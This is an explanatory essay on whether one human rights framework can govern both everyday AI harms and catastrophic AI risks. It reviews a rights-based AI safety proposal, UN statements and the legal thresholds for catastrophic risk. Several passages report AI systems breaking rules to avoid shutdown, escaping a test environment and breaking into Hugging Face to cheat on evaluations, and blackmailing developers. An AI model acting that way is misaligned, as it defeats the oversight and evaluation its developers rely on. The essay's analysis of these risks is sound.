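# Everyday and catastrophic harms from AI, and whether one human rights framework can address both

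## Everyday harms, catastrophic harms and human rights

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who receives a welfare payment, who gets a job interview and whom the police watch, and some of those decisions wrong the people they affect. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could help someone kill on a very large scale, or could escape human control. Human rights are the basic claims that every person has by being human, and since 1948 governments have written them into declarations, treaties and constitutions. A rights-based framework judges AI by whether it respects those rights. Some lawyers, researchers and United Nations officials think such a framework can govern both kinds of harm, while others think the two differ too much in scale, probability and evidence.

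### Two kinds of harm

An everyday harm is one that AI systems in ordinary use already cause to identifiable people. A program that ranks job applicants or screens benefit claims may learn from records of unfair decisions and keep rejecting people of the same sex or ethnic group. A person loses privacy when software infers their mood, behaviour or identity from things they did not choose to disclose, such as a facial expression or a heart rate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, a primer for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) describe both discrimination and loss of privacy.

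Everyday harms can be serious. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) links chatbots that flatter their users' beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised fakes.

A catastrophic harm is death, injury or loss on a scale that a society could not readily absorb or reverse. It could result from misuse, if a general-purpose model gave a novice enough help to make and release a biological weapon. It could also result from loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

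Everyday harms have victims and leave records, whereas researchers studying catastrophic harms rely mostly on tests, laboratory studies, modelling and theory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that by 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public register, held over 1,000 cases in which AI systems had caused harm or nearly done so. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also judged, from evidence available before December 2025, that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

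By July 2026 the United Nations panel was describing mounting evidence that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision, sometimes violate their instructions. In laboratory settings, some systems had broken safety rules to avoid a shutdown. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report and co-chairs the panel, said in the launch statement (United Nations, 2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. This would be true whether the probability of such harm were large or tiny.

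Expert bodies do not always study everyday and catastrophic harms together. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias and privacy, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The panel covered both, discussing privacy and discrimination in its sections on human rights and loss of control in its sections on AI agents and security.

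Existential risk is the extreme case of catastrophic harm. It is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI systems might cause such a loss without killing everyone, by permanently disempowering humanity or by helping a totalitarian government make itself impossible to remove. Unlike other catastrophes, an existential one allows no recovery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies a risk as catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allows for eventual recovery. Some laws set a far lower threshold for catastrophic harm.

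Public debate often uses these terms interchangeably. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found this on both sides. Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, appeared in a 2023 article to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on existential risk, switched just as freely between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". The paper reserves "existential" for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that. The philosopher Toby Ord also applies the word to permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia. His usage fits a discussion of rights better, because people who survive under a permanent tyranny have still lost most of what human rights protect.

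The confusion causes practical problems. Someone may think extinction is far-fetched and still take seriously the possibility of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills a hundred thousand people, because an argument against extinction does not rule out such an epidemic.

### How a human right works

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* that the term "human rights" covers moral claims, a body of law and a social movement. For the moral idea, they draw on the philosopher Henry Shue, who defines a right as a justified demand that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of some good against standard threats. The law adds detail about who must do what and gives people somewhere to complain.

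Each right connects a rights-holder, the person who has it, with a duty-bearer, the state or body that must respect or protect it. When a welfare office wrongly refuses a claim, the applicant is the rights-holder and the state is the duty-bearer. The state is still the duty-bearer if a private contractor runs the service. Under the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, states keep their human rights obligations when they privatise services.

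Some rights are negative, or rights to be left alone, such as the right not to be killed or spied on. A government can honour these rights by doing nothing, but its people would have little security if it let private killers go free. Human rights law therefore also places positive obligations on states, or duties to act, including duties to protect people from private companies.

Lawyers usually sort a state's obligations into three duties. According to the University of Michigan website Human Rights Advocacy and the History of International Human Rights Standards, a consensus on them has formed over the past two decades:

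- To respect a right, the state must not interfere with it. A welfare ministry must not itself use a screening program that discriminates.
- To protect a right, the state must guard people against others who would violate it. It might outlaw discriminatory hiring software and punish employers who use it, or set safety rules for companies whose models could help people make weapons.
- To fulfil a right, the state must create the conditions in which people can enjoy it. It might set up an appeals office for refused applicants, or build hospitals that could cope with an epidemic.

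Treaties do not require states to fulfil every right at once. A poor country may have worse hospitals than a rich one without violating anyone's right to health, provided that it takes real steps to improve them and excludes no group.

The duty to protect is a standard of conduct, according to the commentary to the United Nations principles, so a state does not break the law merely because a company on its territory abuses someone's rights. It breaks the law if the abuse is attributable to the state, or if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. States have some discretion over which steps to choose. A victim of biased hiring software who complains about the state must therefore show both the bias and something that the state should have done and did not do. The survivors of a catastrophe would also have to identify such a failure by the state.

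Rights also differ in whether a state may limit them. Freedom from torture is absolute, so no emergency or public benefit can justify torture. Privacy and peaceful assembly are qualified, so a state may limit them for good reason. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes how the UN Human Rights Committee examines a complaint about a restricted assembly. The committee first asks whether the state interfered with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference had a basis in law and was necessary and proportionate to a permitted aim, such as public safety. A proportionate measure is suitable for its aim, is the mildest that would work, and does not burden people excessively. Chatham House concludes that human rights law does not require a complete ban on facial recognition, but can allow a properly constrained system where there are good safety or security reasons.

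The right to life fits neither label neatly. The law forbids only arbitrary killing, so a police officer can lawfully shoot someone to stop a murder, but a state may not suspend the right even in a national emergency.

### What binds states, and what companies owe

The first international list of these rights was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. It is not legally binding, but it became the basis for treaties that are. The United Nations adopted two of them in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers life, liberty, privacy, fair trials and non-discrimination. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers social security, health, education and working conditions. Leslie and colleagues also list three European instruments: the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953; the European Social Charter of 1961;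 and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gained full legal force in 2009.

If a biased program denies someone a benefit, that person could appeal to both 1966 covenants, to one for equal treatment and to the other for social security. If AI caused mass death, the obvious provisions would be articles 6 and 9 of the civil and political covenant, which protect life and security of person. Every UN member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and about 80 percent have ratified four or more, according to UN figures cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026).

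A human rights treaty binds a state because the state consented to its obligations by ratifying it. Companies do not ratify treaties, and human rights treaties generally place no direct legal duties on them. National law largely determines whether a victim can sue an AI developer.

The Guiding Principles do not change this. They state that nothing in them creates new obligations under international law, and they accordingly describe a state's "duty to protect" but a company's "responsibility to respect". This responsibility is a standard of conduct expected of every company, regardless of size, even where the local government neglects its own duties. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm it is involved in, including harm it did not cause but that is directly linked to its products through its business relationships.

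To do so, a company should publish a policy commitment, provide for remedies where it causes or contributes to harm, and carry out human rights due diligence. Due diligence is a continuing process in which the company assesses its actual and potential effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it. How much it must do depends partly on the severity of a harm, meaning how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) adapts this process to AI models. It starts from the tasks in which a model might plausibly harm human rights, adds likelihood to the measures of risk, and then examines the model's outputs in particular uses.

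Geography complicates the division of labour between states and companies. A state owes its human rights duties mainly to people within its own territory or jurisdiction, and international law does not generally require it to regulate what its companies do abroad, according to the commentary to the United Nations principles. Yet companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations panel, and most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable ones. So for most of the world's people, the state that owes them protection is not the one with authority over the developer. The company's responsibility extends to everyone its operations affect, in any country, but it is weaker in law than the state's duty.

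### One question and six steps

In a case of everyday harm, a program wrongly flags a disabled woman's benefit claim as fraudulent and the office stops her payments. She can be identified and there is a record of her case, so a court can examine what happened and the state can restore the money with compensation. In a case of catastrophic risk, evaluators conclude that a new model has a small chance of helping someone cause mass death, though they cannot estimate that chance with confidence. Nobody has died, the potential victims cannot be identified, and no court could compensate the dead afterwards.

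The existing texts do not settle whether one list of rights, and one method of applying it, can govern both everyday and catastrophic harms. Under the Guiding Principles, the purpose of assessment is to understand "specific impacts on specific people", which describes everyday harms well but catastrophic harms badly. However, the same principles also cover potential harm, which they say should be prevented, as well as actual harm, which they say should be remedied. Shue's formula is similarly unclear, since an unprecedented catastrophe may or may not count as a "standard threat".

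Applying or judging such a framework requires six steps in order, because each step uses the result of the previous one.

1. Sort the harm. The assessor decides whether it is everyday or catastrophic, and watches for accumulative risk, the possibility that many smaller harms add up until a society can no longer withstand a shock.
2. Name the right, the people who hold it and the body that must protect it. For the stopped payments this is fairly simple. For the dangerous model the rights-holders may live in every country.
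3. Rate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, which means comparing a certain injury to one person with an uncertain injury to millions.
4. Settle conflicts between rights. If a company scans its users' conversations for attempts to build weapons, it may protect lives, and it certainly intrudes on privacy.
5. Write the rules. Legislators choose what to require of public bodies, developers and the firms that use AI, and whether to draw red lines, which forbid a use or capability whatever its benefits.
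6. Check the effects, both on the harm that the rules address and on the attention left for the other kind. Regulators have little to build on here: the United Nations panel found over 40 types of AI governance instrument in existence and little measurement of whether they work.

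## Why some propose one framework for both, and why others object

The first decision, before classifying harms or identifying rights, is whether one framework should cover both everyday and catastrophic harms. Governments could instead keep two regimes, with equality and privacy law for everyday harms and something closer to nuclear safety rules for catastrophic ones. People who prefer a single framework mostly hope it will provide either general principles that still apply when AI does something nobody foresaw, or rules that people can support even when they disagree about which dangers matter most.

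### A proposal built on negative rights

Ondrej Bajgar, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, and Jan Horenovsky, of the law faculty at Charles University in Prague, argue that every civilian AI system should respect a short list of human rights, and that an international convention should make this binding. They set out their proposal in detail in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023).

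Bajgar and Horenovsky start from a well-known weakness of narrow instructions. A recommender system is software that chooses what a website's user sees next. If its only goal is to keep people on the site, it may push them towards more extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. The software would be following its instruction but producing a result nobody wanted. Legislators could forbid that particular behaviour, but narrow rules usually address problems that have already appeared, and more capable systems will find solutions that no legislator imagined. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that specific fixes will probably outperform general principles in their own areas for a long time, but they worry about new problems that no specific fix covers.

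A principle meant to bind developers in every country also needs wide support. People disagree too deeply about "human values" for a principle based on them to get that support, but some rights are more widely accepted. The constitution of China, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights all recognise certain basic protections, though governments observe them unevenly.

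The list would contain only negative rights. A positive right entitles someone to a good or service, such as schooling or a pension, and the state is its natural provider. There is no reason to require every AI system, including one that trades shares, to supply pensions. Governments also disagree more about economic and social rights than about the right not to be killed. Bajgar and Horenovsky would therefore begin with rights such as life, security of person, property and freedom from torture, and add others as governments come to accept them. They argue that even authoritarian governments do not want AI autonomously violating people's rights in their streets.

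That last argument works only for AI that acts without orders. When a government uses facial recognition to track its critics, the system is doing what the government wants, and the proposal sets military and security uses aside. The short starting list also leaves gaps in civilian life. It protects people much better from being killed by an AI system than from losing income because of one. Social security is a positive right, so the list would not protect the disabled woman whose benefit payments a program wrongly stopped. Bajgar and Horenovsky would consider adding a rule against interfering with someone's access to a service, but only where states agree on it.

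### How an AI system would apply the list

A phrase such as "the right to life" does not specify what a machine or a person should do in a given case. To give such phrases content, Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular court or similar body would judge that it is. The judges would ask which rights are relevant, whether the AI's conduct interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference, and would then give a yes-or-no answer. To comply with human rights, an AI would need to predict that judgment, as lawyers do when they tell a client whether a plan is legal.

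Most plans would never reach a court. Before acting, the AI system would estimate how likely each plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, and combine the two into an expected penalty. Killing someone would carry a higher penalty than cutting off their little finger, and killing several people a higher one still. The system would discard any plan whose expected penalty exceeded a set threshold and favour the safer of the remaining plans. The threshold has to be slightly above zero, because almost every action carries some risk and a system that tolerated none could hardly act. People accept some risk from other technologies. In the United States, road crashes killed about 13 people in 2018 for every 100,000 registered vehicles.

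The penalty must also be large enough that success at the system's main task can never outweigh it. Suppose that *R* is the largest reward the system could earn from its task, that doing nothing earns zero, and that *q* is the highest probability of a violation that society will tolerate. A penalty of *R*/*q* is then sufficient. A plan with a violation probability of exactly *q* has an expected penalty of *q* × *R*/*q*, or *R*, which cancels the largest possible reward. Any riskier plan leaves the system worse off than doing nothing. If *q* is one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times the maximum reward. (The published formula instead divides *R* by the probability with which the system should respect the right. With that probability close to one, the penalty would barely exceed *R* and would deter almost nothing, so the formula appears to contain a slip.)

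This arithmetic fails if the reward has no upper limit, because a large enough reward could then outweigh any fixed penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open whether developers can limit the reward for every useful task.

The system would learn to predict judgments from people's ratings of its plans, from statutes and from past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Private firms would supply most of the training data, much as law firms now give most legal advice. Bajgar and Horenovsky tried the idea on GPT-3, a 2020 language model. They described a recommender system that would feed people conspiracy videos to make their clicks more predictable, and GPT-3's output was that this violated the spirit of freedom of thought. They did not present the trial as proof of reliability. When a system's predictions are uncertain, they want it to choose a plan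 that is clearly permissible or to ask a person.

### What the proposal leaves unsolved

Bajgar and Horenovsky offer a framing for technical work, not a finished method. They assume that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their own actions. They also list several ways the scheme could fail.

The most troubling problem is that an AI system trained to satisfy a court has an incentive to deceive or manipulate it. They call this one of the main open challenges. As partial remedies, they propose giving judges their own AI tools and letting them revise a judgment years later if a deception comes to light. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) recount a case from that year in which OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to collect data for cheating on evaluations. Evaluations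 differ from courts, but both give an AI system an incentive to obtain a good verdict by means other than good conduct.

The scheme also gives only limited protection against harms that arise from the way AI systems and society interact, because both the system and the judges may fail to predict them. It therefore mostly does not cover accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up. It fits loss of control better, because the danger there comes from plans that the AI system makes and could in principle reject.

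The remaining difficulties are political. Negotiators may weaken the list, and states may ignore it. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite the mostly successful efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as a model. They also suggest an international agency that would do its own monitoring and adjudication, but they expect national courts to do most of the enforcement. Those courts would need access to the companies, but most countries have no leading AI developer within their jurisdiction.

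### Agreement without shared reasons

Supporters also hope a single framework could bring together people who distrust each other's priorities. A bishop and an atheist can both vote for a law against torture without settling why torture is wrong. In 1994 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a particular result and leave the theory behind it open. In 2021 Stix and Maas called for such an agreement in AI policy between people who work on the problems of current systems and those who work on the long-term dangers of advanced ones.

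People who disagree about the probability of extinction could still support the same rule, such as one requiring outside evaluators to test a model before its release. A privacy lawyer could support this rule because the tests may reveal that the model repeats people's personal data, and a biosecurity researcher could support it because they may show that the model helps novices make a pathogen.

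Bajgar and Horenovsky think human rights are a good basis for such an agreement, partly because writers on both near-term and long-term problems already use them. States also accept basic rights on different religious, ethical and political grounds. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore rely on the observation that the protections overlap in practice, and offer no moral argument for rights.

There are signs of such an overlap. The Institute for Human Rights and Business has no special interest in existential risk, but its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes large-scale harm from accidents, malicious use and loss of control among its concerns, and asks for mandatory incident disclosure and independent verification. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI, has been endorsed by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute,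 part of the American trade union movement, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence, have also endorsed it, although all these organisations would struggle to agree on a shared philosophy.

Signing a declaration is easy, however. Bajgar and Horenovsky themselves quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observed that people who draft charters keep them abstract to win agreement, which postpones disputes about what they mean. Lists of AI principles have the same weakness. A 2019 review of 84 such lists found that 60 included the avoidance of harm and 47 included privacy, but Bajgar and Horenovsky say almost all of them lack detail on what these words mean.

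An adjudicating body could settle disputes about meaning, but it could not decide how a regulator should divide its inspectors between hiring software and models that might help build weapons. An agreement that leaves out people's reasons gives little guidance on that choice, because people would need those reasons to decide which harm to put first.

### Türk's speech and open letter

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has become the most prominent official to place both kinds of harm under human rights. His emphasis shifted during 2026. In February, he gave an interview at an AI summit in New Delhi. UN News (2026) listed among the interview's main points that inequity, bias and discrimination are the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid expansion.

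On 7 September he opened a session of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva with a speech of about half an hour, *HRC63* (2026), mostly on war, poverty and repression. He said he shared the concerns of people inside the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considers an AI system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety before it is too late. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

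Türk next discussed AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and later described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. He offered human rights as a way to navigate all these issues but did not explain in the speech how to weigh one against another.

Turk also did not say what the existential risk was. Farge reports for Reuters, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, that his office said the risks included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems. A permanent loss of democracy could be existential in Toby Ord's broad sense, but a disrupted communications network would normally be a catastrophe at most, and often much less.

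A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent an open letter to states and AI developers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just resigned with a warning about extinction, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged companies to pace their development so that safeguards could keep up. Türk welcomed Amodei's proposal. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he added that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" either to address existing harms or to stop advanced models from bypassing human safeguards. He considered the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security to be under threat.

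The letter asks countries that host frontier companies to make those companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence. It also asks the countries to verify what the companies' models can do. Incident reports and due diligence suit either kind of harm, since a company can report a discriminatory decision as well as a model's escape from a test. Verifying capabilities matters mainly for catastrophic harms. Türk also called on states and companies to work through international bodies on governing frontier models, "grounded in international human rights law", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

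In a June 2026 report, the High Commissioner's office had already made due diligence the foundation of states' duties throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

The letter has a weaker legal basis than its tone suggests. Türk wrote that the few states hosting frontier companies have a "particular obligation" to make them act responsibly. But those states' human rights duties mostly apply within their own borders, and a catastrophe could spread beyond them. Türk can put catastrophic risk on the human rights agenda, but neither he nor the Human Rights Council can legally require governments to act on it.

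### Objections from human rights advocates

Some of the sharpest critics of the focus on existential risk are human rights advocates. They accept rights as the standard for judging AI, but mostly dispute who decides which harms come first and what vocabulary is used to make that decision.

In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024), the international digital rights organisation Access Now criticises groups close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. It calls their approach to AI governance "radically utilitarian" and "fundamentally misaligned with human rights", and says they distract the public from real harms by drawing attention to speculative ones.

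The charge of utilitarianism does concern rights themselves. A utilitarian judges an action by the total welfare it produces. If a surveillance programme slightly lowered the chance of extinction, a utilitarian who counted the billions of people who might live in the future could favour it whatever it did to people's privacy now. Someone who takes rights seriously would object that a government must not treat people's rights as one more quantity to add up.

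But people can worry about existential risk without accepting that sum, as Bajgar and Horenovsky do. Bajgar worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and received money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so he comes from the community that Access Now criticises. He and Horenovsky nevertheless hold that an AI system should never violate human rights in pursuit of its other goals. They enforce this rule with expected penalties, a method familiar to utilitarians, but the penalties are meant to stop the system from trading rights for rewards.

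Access Now also wrote of "science fiction risks that will never materialize". Later events have weakened that prediction. Within two years, developers reported that their models had broken out of test environments, and the UN's scientific panel described AI agents that violated their instructions. These events make it hard to dismiss loss of control as fiction, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

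The complaint about distraction is a separate factual claim that researchers can test. Even if it is correct, Access Now's own account suggests that distraction is only part of the problem. The organisation also blames industry lobbying for weakening AI rules, and objects that the European Union's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. Closing every organisation that works on existential risk would not remove those exemptions, and neither would Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, which sets security uses aside.

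Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, object to treating risk as an objective property of a model. They wrote shortly after Türk's letter, when warnings from AI companies dominated the news. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that companies often publish the lists others adopt. Once risk is treated as a technical problem, in their view, the discussion turns to safeguards and thresholds, and the company's own experts seem like the right people to handle it. People's rights, accountability and what victims are owed then get less attention.

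They give two examples from 2026. In June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government soon issued an export control directive, citing a possible way round the safeguards that could give users tools for cyberattacks, and Anthropic suspended access. Anthropic disputed the finding, and the government later lifted the restrictions without setting out a clear process or standard of evidence. The discussion nevertheless centred on what the models could do and where to set the thresholds.

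The other example is the break-in at Hugging Face. News reports described a "rogue" agent and AI out of control. An independent investigation excluded governance but still described several human decisions that contributed to the incident. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. Describing the incident as the work of a rogue machine makes it easy to forget to ask what the company did with that knowledge.

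This is a strong criticism of how people talk about risk, but it is not an argument against applying human rights to catastrophe. Domino and Weedon's questions about accountability and remedy matter at least as much when the possible harm is mass death. Technical work is still needed to measure whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, because human rights principles cannot settle that question. Human rights law can identify who must act on the result and to whom they must justify themselves.

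Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* makes a similar complaint about a recent shift in focus. It argues that AI governance until recently centred on harms that experts and civil society had documented, such as welfare software that threatened people's access to public services. It calls for putting human rights at the centre so that people can decide on their own terms what future they want. This is also an argument about who sets the agenda, and it is compatible with a framework that covers both kinds of harm.

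### Objections from the side of catastrophe

People whose main concern is catastrophe can make the opposite complaint, that a broad rights agenda dilutes their work. Diplomats and regulators have limited time. The United States and China might agree to ban models that help make biological weapons, but fail to sign anything if the same text also had to settle discrimination, working conditions and environmental damage. Delay in fixing biased hiring software does real harm, but later governments can still fix the software, while extinction is irreversible. On this view, a narrow agreement on catastrophe should come first.

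This is again a dispute about priorities, as both the speech and the proposal show. Türk's requests on AI went from red lines to employment within a few sentences. Bajgar and Horenovsky keep their first list short for much the same reason an objector would. They want to start with rights on which states already agree and leave the contested ones for later. This reduces the danger of dilution but gives up much of the protection against everyday harm that attracts groups such as Access Now to a single framework.

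The argument for a narrow agreement also has a weak point. A treaty on catastrophe would need some of the same measures that rights groups have asked for, including incident reports and outside verification. A government might find it easier to pass one law with support from both sides than two laws with half the support each. Whether this gain justifies a longer negotiation depends on the measure. Incident reporting would clearly be useful to both sides, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would do little for someone wrongly refused a job.

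Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss two further objections that do concern rights as such. A utilitarian may say that fixed constraints stop an AI system from producing the best possible outcome. They reply that few acceptable ethical theories recommend futures full of rights violations, and that any loss is probably small compared with the benefit of restraining systems with worse goals. This reply is reasonable for ordinary cases but less convincing in an emergency, when protecting lives might require limits on other people's rights. The outcome then depends on how a court balances the competing rights.

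The other objection is that a short list of abstract rights leaves judges to decide much of what AI may do, when critics argue that elected legislatures should make such decisions. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose to leave national and regional bodies some room to differ, and to build checks and balances into the institutions. They do not claim to have designed those institutions yet.

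## Sorting a harm as everyday or catastrophic

Researchers often divide AI harms into "near-term" and "long-term", but they use these terms to describe more than timing. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found four ideas behind the labels: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Some writers switched between these ideas within a single definition. For example, a 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced AI would have to be.

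The confusion leads people to argue against claims their opponents didn't make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warning Etzioni was answering, had not assumed that it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether it was important, or even possible, to do useful work on the problem yet.

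The labels also leave out harms that come from near-term technology but have long-term effects. An AI system already in use might do damage that lasts for generations, for instance by entrenching inequality or permanently lowering the privacy people expect.

### Seven questions about a harm

Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to sort research projects, and four dimensions are enough for that. Someone sorting harms needs to split "extreme" and "certain" further, and to ask who suffers. The resulting seven questions are how many people the harm affects, how badly it affects each of them, whether anyone can undo it, how likely it is, when it would happen, how good the evidence is, and who bears it.

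Probability and strength of evidence are easy to confuse. A forecaster can check a 10 percent chance of rain against thousands of past days, but an expert who gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe has no past cases to check. One new discovery could reasonably move the expert's estimate to 2 percent or to 40.

Four examples show how the answers vary. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Biased hiring tool | Mass facial recognition | AI-assisted pathogen | Loss of control of an AI system |
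|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Thousands, or far more if many employers buy the same tool | Everyone who passes a camera | A handful to many millions | Nobody to everyone |
| Gravity for each | Lost income and unequal treatment | Slight for most, severe for a wrongly arrested person or a dissident | Illness or death | Anything from a data breach to death |
| Reversibility | Partial, through compensation or a new decision | Poor, since people cannot change their faces | None for the dead, though societies can recover from epidemics | Good for a contained escape, none for a permanent one |
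| Probability | Already happening | Already happening | Disputed | Small escapes have happened; the chance of a catastrophe is disputed |
| Timing | Now | Now, with effects that build over years | Possible once a capable model is available | Unknown for the worst cases |
| Evidence | Audits, records and court cases | Good on where police use it, weaker on how it changes behaviour | Tests of models and expert judgement | Incidents during tests, experiments and theory |
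| Who bears it | Groups that past employers treated unfairly | Everyone, but minorities and government critics most | Everyone, but the old, the sick and the poor most | Possibly everyone, including people not yet born |

If a catastrophe is a loss that a society could not readily absorb or reverse, only the first three rows determine whether a harm is catastrophic. Probability and evidence matter for deciding how to respond. A pandemic is still a catastrophe if it is very unlikely, and a minor injustice is still an everyday harm if it is certain. Calling extinction "speculative" answers the question in the sixth row but does not change the answers in the first three.

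The two right-hand columns contain wide ranges because the same kind of event can have very different outcomes. An attacker's pathogen may infect nobody, and an AI agent that escapes from a test may only read some files. An assessor should record both what happened and what could plausibly have happened. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites recent break-ins by AI models as examples of once-hypothetical risks that are now documented. However, such incidents provide little evidence about how many people a worse escape would harm.

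### Where the law draws the line

Company lawyers cannot apply a phrase like "could not readily absorb", so legislators have set numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

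The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

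- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers only models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It excludes risks from information that people could readily find elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government.

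New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Legislature uses the same definition almost word for word, and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The original act set a different threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since passed a law that takes effect the same day as New York's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as virtually identical to the other two.

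The move from 100 people to just over 50 in a few months suggests that legislators were looking for a workable trigger and had not found a natural boundary. Fifty-one is also tiny beside the 800 million people that *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses as its threshold. The loss of 51 people is terrible, but a large state can absorb it, much as it absorbs an air crash.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single death or a single breach of such an obligation is enough, so a biased hiring decision could qualify.

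The Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Discrimination and mass death can both fall under this definition, which makes it broader than the American one and much harder to apply consistently.

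### What a fixed number misses

Suppose someone uses a frontier model's expert help to carry out a chemical attack. California's definition counts deaths and serious injuries equally, and the toll must exceed 50 people to cross its threshold. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would cross it, but one that killed 50 people and seriously injured nobody else would not.

The cutoff matters less than it seems to, because the definition concerns a risk. A model that could help kill 49 people with a chemical weapon could almost certainly help kill 51, so its developer would have to treat the risk as catastrophic whatever the toll of a particular attack. California and New York also use a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Any death or bodily injury from loss of control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident", even if it affects only one person.

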